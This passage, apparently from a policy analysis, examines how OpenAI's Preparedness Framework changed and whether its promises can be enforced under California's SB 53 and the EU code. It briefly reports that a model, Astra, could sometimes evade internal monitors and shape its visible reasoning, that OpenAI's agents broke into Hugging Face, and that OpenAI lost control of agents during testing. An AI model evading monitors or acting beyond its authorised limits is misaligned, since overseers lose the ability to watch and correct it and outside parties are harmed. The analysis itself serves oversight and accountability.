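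He called the new clauses about outside evaluators "weaker but more honest" than the audit promise, which he believed OpenAI had ignored. He has a point, because version 2 makes clear that outside checks are at OpenAI's discretion, while a reader of the beta in 2024 would have assumed that independent auditors were checking the ratings. But the new clauses don't settle what happened in the previous 16 months, and OpenAI could have been more honest by stating that it was withdrawing the promise.

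Mowshowitz found "a lot to like" in version 2, including stronger chemical and biological thresholds, but judged it "on net like a step backwards". He credited OpenAI with being clear that the document did not commit it to anything, which he thought much better than making commitments it did not intend to keep. He was uneasy that OpenAI changed its rules just before releasing o3. He expected that leadership could alter the rules and carry on if it ever found them inconvenient.

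The two reviewers disagreed about the removal of unknown unknowns. Stein-Perlman was pleased. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only once a new danger was known, whereas the old approach had treated unidentified dangers as a threat in their own right. His objection does little to justify the rating, but it is a strong argument for the duty to keep searching for such dangers, and OpenAI gave no reason in the change log for dropping that duty.

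### The missing case for the changes

Under the beta's amendment rule, a team that wanted a change had to submit a written case summarizing the evidence in favor "(and evidence against)", and the board would get a copy.

Had the rule been applied to the audit clause, directors would have understood what the company was giving up from a short summary like this one. The proposal replaces the clause with optional outside evaluation. The case for the change is that few outsiders can reproduce OpenAI's experiments, and a faster release schedule leaves no time to arrange audits. The case against it is that METR and Apollo Research already know how to test these models, the clause allows a less demanding review of methods, and without the clause nobody outside the company checks the scores.

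No such case is public, for audits or for any other change. The nearest thing is a page in version 2 headed "Why we're updating the Preparedness Framework", where OpenAI gives four reasons:

- stronger models will require more planning and coordination of safeguards;
- more frequent releases require tests that can keep up;
- with more companies building advanced models, OpenAI should share its latest thinking;
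- OpenAI and the wider field have gained experience.

The second reason helps explain why OpenAI dropped a trigger based on compute. None of the four reasons explains why the board should stop getting a monthly report, and the page includes no evidence against any change.

OpenAI may still have followed its amendment rule, because it never promised to publish such cases. Outsiders can't verify whether anyone wrote the case. If it exists, OpenAI could release it with little risk, since the arguments for and against a reporting schedule contain no dangerous information.

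Version 2 drops the rule itself. The SAG now reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides as usual. OpenAI no longer requires a summary of the evidence for or against the change. The log also omits the removal of this rule, which makes future reductions easier to approve because no one has to write down their drawbacks.

### What version 2 added

OpenAI also made procedural promises that had no equivalent in the beta, or only a rough one.

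| New promise | What OpenAI undertook | What loosens it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of noncompliance | To track and investigate reported or otherwise identified breaches, and to correct those it substantiates | "Appropriately"; no deadline or named investigator | Nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Capabilities Report | To compile test results for the SAG before each covered deployment | OpenAI decides which deployments are covered | Results in system cards for major deployments |
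| Safeguards Report | To document the safety measures a dangerous model needs and how well they work | No minimum level of assurance | Information about the measures, with redactions |
| Yearly review | To review the framework "at least once a year" | "Potentially update" | A new version, if there is one |
| Notice of lowered safeguards | To acknowledge publicly any adjustment made because of a rival's release | OpenAI assesses whether the conditions apply | The acknowledgment |
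| Security audits | To have third parties regularly validate security for models at the high threshold | "Regularly" | Public summaries |

The two reports are the core of the new system. When a model crosses the high threshold in biology, for example, automated tests show this first. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The SAG can accept the finding or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts.

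Staff then list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm. For instance, a user might trick it into answering, or someone OpenAI has banned might open a new account. For each route, staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it must meet. The Safeguards Report covers the routes, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The SAG can recommend release, request more tests or call for stronger safeguards, and leadership makes the final decision.

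This is a better design than the beta's. A single rating of "medium" after mitigations could be given despite a strong defense against one kind of attack and a weak one against another, whereas the new report must cover each kind. The new design's main weakness, which Stein-Perlman pointed out, is that OpenAI does not specify how sure anyone must be. The risk must be "sufficiently" minimized, and the people who decide whether it has been also want to release the model.

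The promise to investigate breaches fills a gap, since the beta had no procedure for cases where OpenAI didn't follow it. An employee who learns that the company has deployed a powerful internal agent without a Capabilities Report can now report this as a violation, and OpenAI has to investigate. The words "otherwise identified" should also cover a breach that a journalist or researcher points out. However, the clause applies to violations of "this policy", which on a plain reading means version 2, so it would be of little use to someone asking why there was no audit in 2024.

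OpenAI describes the appendix containing the security audits as a set of illustrative examples, but the section on security says "We will require the following practices". The specific wording should prevail over the general introduction. If so, OpenAI removed independent audits of its test results from the framework but promised independent audits of its security in the same document.

### Was there a review by April 2026?

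The first yearly review was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI published no new version by then and announced no review. An unannounced review that led to no changes would still satisfy the clause, because OpenAI promised only to "potentially update" the text and did not promise to report the outcome.

The best sign of any review came six weeks later, on 28 May, when OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Somebody must have read the Preparedness Framework closely to produce the new document, but showing that existing rules satisfy a law doesn't require asking whether they are still good enough.

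Less than three months after that, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". If a review took place by April, it either missed the problem or did not lead to a timely fix. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI was careless, since the models improved quickly over those months. If the rewrite announced in August was itself the first review, it was four months late. Whether OpenAI kept this promise is **unverifiable** from the public evidence.

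### Astra and the update that was due first

The rules for critical models were the most obviously unfinished part of version 2. OpenAI described safeguards for the high threshold in some detail. For the critical threshold, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

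In 2025, Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to critical capabilities. Mowshowitz suspected that the company thought the critical level was still too far off to worry about, but he was "not at all confident" that it was, and OpenAI's models reached it about 16 months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI adopts version 2 and expects to update it before any model becomes critical |
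| 6 August 2026 | It concludes that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August 2026 | It announces that it will revise the framework |
| 28 August 2026 | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September 2026 | It designates Astra as critical |
| 3 September 2026 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the designation was strong. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

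OpenAI therefore missed its own expectation, whichever date one uses for Astra reaching the threshold. It designated and released the model under a framework it had already said it expected to revise. "We expect" is weaker than "we will", so this was a failed forecast rather than a broken promise. The forecast still mattered because an update was the natural place to set the missing standard.

It is harder to determine whether OpenAI also broke the rule about halting development. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and held back some larger training runs for longer. Other work on Astra continued throughout August, but at that point OpenAI had only said that the model might be critical. By the time it designated the model critical, it had put in place new measures that it believed reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety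 overview* (2026) lists several of them, including encryption of the model's files, monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

In OpenAI's favor, the rule requires it to have "specified" safeguards but not to have written them into the framework, so internal requirements and a public account of them could satisfy the rule. But this reading lets the company write the standard just before it releases a model. OpenAI drew up its standard in August 2026, when Astra was nearly finished, so the standard was likely to be one Astra could meet and less likely to constrain the release decision than one set in 2025.

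An earlier standard might have had to specify how reliable monitoring must be for a critical model, but Version 2 contains no such requirement. OpenAI reported that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions. It also found that the model was better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Without a reliability requirement, readers can't compare these results with a limit that OpenAI had set in advance.

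The framework had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also did not use the rule about rivals' unsafe releases to justify a lower standard, and instead argued in its 1 September announcement that Astra's own safeguards were sufficient.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework again. Constantin added that most of the framework dated from December 2023, which is misleading about the procedures, since few of them survived the 2025 rewrite. OpenAI itself wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and gave no date.

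No new version had appeared by early December 2026, more than three months later, though OpenAI had published a good deal about safety in the meantime. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers model alignment, isolated test environments and monitoring from training to release, much the same topics as the planned revision. It may preview the new framework, but it does not replace version 2.

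There is therefore no new text to assess on drills, audits or regular reports to the board. The August announcement does not mention drills or board reports. On outside scrutiny, OpenAI wrote that it intended "to involve external organizations" as its approach developed, and the embedded assessments it announced in November are a substantial step in that direction. But they rest on separate agreements with four organizations, so OpenAI could let them expire without amending its framework or logging the change.

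## Whether the promises can be enforced

OpenAI adopted the beta framework voluntarily, and no American law required the company to follow it. In January 2026 California began requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. That requirement came too late to apply to the beta, but it affects what OpenAI now promises and in which document.

### What could follow in 2024

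The most immediate consequence of breaking a promise was bad publicity. This may have prompted OpenAI to publish the scorecard, which appeared five days after Stein-Perlman complained that it was overdue, although the company may have been about to publish it anyway. But critics can only complain about broken promises they know about, so they couldn't embarrass OpenAI over a missing board report unless they learned it was missing.

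Employees were more able than outsiders to notice a broken promise, but they could lose their jobs for speaking up. They could complain to managers or directors, or talk to a journalist, as several did about rushed testing.

The remaining possibility was a consumer-protection claim, since states prohibit deceptive business practices. Breaking a promise isn't deceptive in itself, so a state would usually have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it or later misdescribed what it had done. The company's February 2025 statement that it had "established a governance structure to uphold procedural commitments" would be a better target than the beta, because it describes something OpenAI said it had already done. A state would still have to prove that the statement was misleading, and a court might doubt that ChatGPT's customers cared about safety drills.

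No regulator appears to have brought such a case over the beta's audits, drills or reports. States have since used this kind of law against OpenAI for other conduct. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued over the dangers of ChatGPT under the state's deceptive practices act. On 16 November, California sued over the Hugging Face break-in under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

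The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

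The complaint focuses on events in 2026, so a win for California would not show that OpenAI broke its 2023 promises. But the attorney general was able to issue subpoenas, which outsiders can't do, though according to the complaint, OpenAI answered mostly with public information and redacted messages. An investigator could use the same power to request all 15 monthly reports.

### The California act

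Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The requirement to comply makes a company's own rules legally binding.

The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The beta framework's economic threshold was in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

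The act requires the framework to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the act does not prescribe one. A company could comply by describing a modest program of outside testing and then carrying it out.

Other duties resemble some of the beta's promises:

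- **Results.** When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can contain them.
- **Regular reports.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
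- **Changes.** It must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- **Honesty.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but this protects only the statements, not a failure to comply.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general. Since ignoring the framework is a violation, these employees can now report a broken promise without showing that it put anyone in danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

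The quarterly summaries are the closest legal equivalent of the beta's monthly report, but they go to the state rather than the board. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the public still can't check whether a company sent them.

The act had a serious gap when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as an injury caused by a loss of control. OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

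### The European code

The European Union's AI Act also regulates the most capable general-purpose models. Its duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed it.

The code requires more of companies than California does. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market, and they report serious incidents. They also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception resembles the beta's condition that OpenAI could find "qualified and effective auditors", but signatories are expected to start looking early. The evaluators test the model, so this is closer to external testing than to an audit of the company's reported scores.

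| | California act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who decides the safety steps | The company, within ten required topics | The code sets many of them |
| Outside evaluation | The company describes its approach and reports what took place | Expected for covered models, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission |
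| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it would be $600 million, compared with at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, for one violation in California. California Legislature staff noted that an earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million.

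### OpenAI's separate legal document

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to satisfy both sets of rules. OpenAI states in the document that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California act. The table compares this framework with the eleven promises in the beta.

| No. | Promise in the beta | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scorecard | Three risk tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, none yet for harmful manipulation; a report for each model |
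| 2 | Repeated testing | Tests before deployment; assessment "may take place" at other stages |
| 3 | Testing of fine-tuned versions | Absent |
| 4 | Search for unknown risks | "Structured processes" to identify risks, with no promise of a continual search |
| 5 | Forecasting | Absent |
| 6 | Monthly report | Absent; the SSC sees material changes to the framework |
| 7 | Internal visibility | Absent |
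| 8 | Rotation of the SAG | Absent, with a pointer to the Preparedness Framework for details of governance |
| 9 | Independent audits | Audits of security only |
| 10 | External access | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
| 11 | Safety drills | Absent, though there is an incident response plan |

OpenAI also took on duties that were not in the beta. It must decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it must publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, in a change log within 30 days. If the change log rule had applied to version 2, OpenAI would have had to give reasons for its material changes, perhaps including the removal of the audit clause.

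OpenAI also promised to assess every year whether the framework is adequate, counting from the date each set of rules took effect. The first assessment for California is due by 1 January 2027. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the European code, it must draw up a plan to fix the problem.

OpenAI says it keeps the two documents separate because the Frontier Governance Framework covers the "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It also says the Preparedness Framework can use a different definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on how much computing power a model took to train. These reasons are sensible, since a company may want to experiment with safety methods without rewriting a legal document each time.

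The separation also helps OpenAI legally. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as its framework under the act, OpenAI can break a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework without violating the duty to comply. The promise to investigate violations of version 2, for example, would then be as voluntary as the drills were in 2024.

A prosecutor could dispute this. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The legal document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on governance, so a prosecutor could argue that the appendix is part of the legal document. But referring readers to an appendix is a weaker commitment than promising to follow it. Until a court or the attorney general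 takes a position, it is safer to assume that promises found only in the Preparedness Framework are not enforceable under the duty to comply.

The ban on false statements offers some protection either way, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI is free to skip a voluntary test, it can't knowingly tell the public that it ran the skipped test.

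### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public attempt to hold OpenAI to its framework under the act came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the allegation was based on version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

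GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated high for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

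Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to know how autonomous the model was. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's weakest point is the timing, because it published its clarification with the model, when the stricter reading would have required more safeguards. Its explanation would be easier to accept if it had clarified the rule months earlier. Even so, an unclear rule makes a violation harder to prove, which benefits the company that wrote the rule.

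The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty over the release is publicly known. The case therefore has not established whether California will treat a framework as binding when its wording is disputed. The beta would have raised the same problem, more for the audits than for the drills, because it let the SAG decide when audits took place.

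In September the Midas Project made a new allegation, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had described three risk tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, but had not published which tier GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra fell into in any of these areas. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group counted at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published results for these models, remained the foundation of its approach.

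That reply works fairly well for cybersecurity, since the critical rating OpenAI gave Astra closely matches the description of tier 3. It works badly for loss of control, which is not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did publish evidence about loss of control, including a finding that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. But the description of tier 2 includes "reliably" evading detection, so readers could not tell from this result which tier OpenAI thought the model had reached.

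OpenAI could argue that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments rather than the tiers themselves. But the act separately requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. A complaint about a missing summary for loss of control is stronger than one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on how OpenAI interprets its own words.

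### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

A company that is legally required to follow its own framework has a reason to put fewer promises in it. Suppose two laboratories plan a yearly drill, but only one includes it in its framework. If both cancel the drill, only the one that promised it has broken the law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under the act it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

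OpenAI's legal document fits this argument because it makes outside input optional and leaves out drills and monthly reports. Lawyers would advise wording like this for any document that a prosecutor might read.

But OpenAI dropped most of the beta's promises in April 2025, more than five months before Newsom signed the California act, so enforcement under the act can't explain the decision. OpenAI could have been preparing for future laws, although nothing in its stated reasons suggests this. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill that OpenAI opposed.

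In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which reported the finding, describes a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The finding doesn't establish the cause. The California act was already in force and may have contributed, but competition between laboratories could have produced the same result without any law.

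OpenAI also met a specific obligation on time in one small case. In October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. The agreement gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The review criticizes this as the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors sit on its board alone. The condition had a deadline and a regulator who could check it, whereas the beta's promises had no such regulator.

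Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less, mainly because they can choose which promises become binding. A law that sets a minimum for everyone avoids much of the problem, because a company can't escape a duty by leaving it out of its framework. The European code partly does this for outside evaluation. Neither the California act nor OpenAI's account of the code mentions a yearly emergency drill, though that duty would be easy to define and check.

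In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to set a stronger minimum by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the rules might be necessary. The current act's revenue threshold reduces the threat to smaller competitors, since a startup earning less than $500 million a year does not have to publish a framework.
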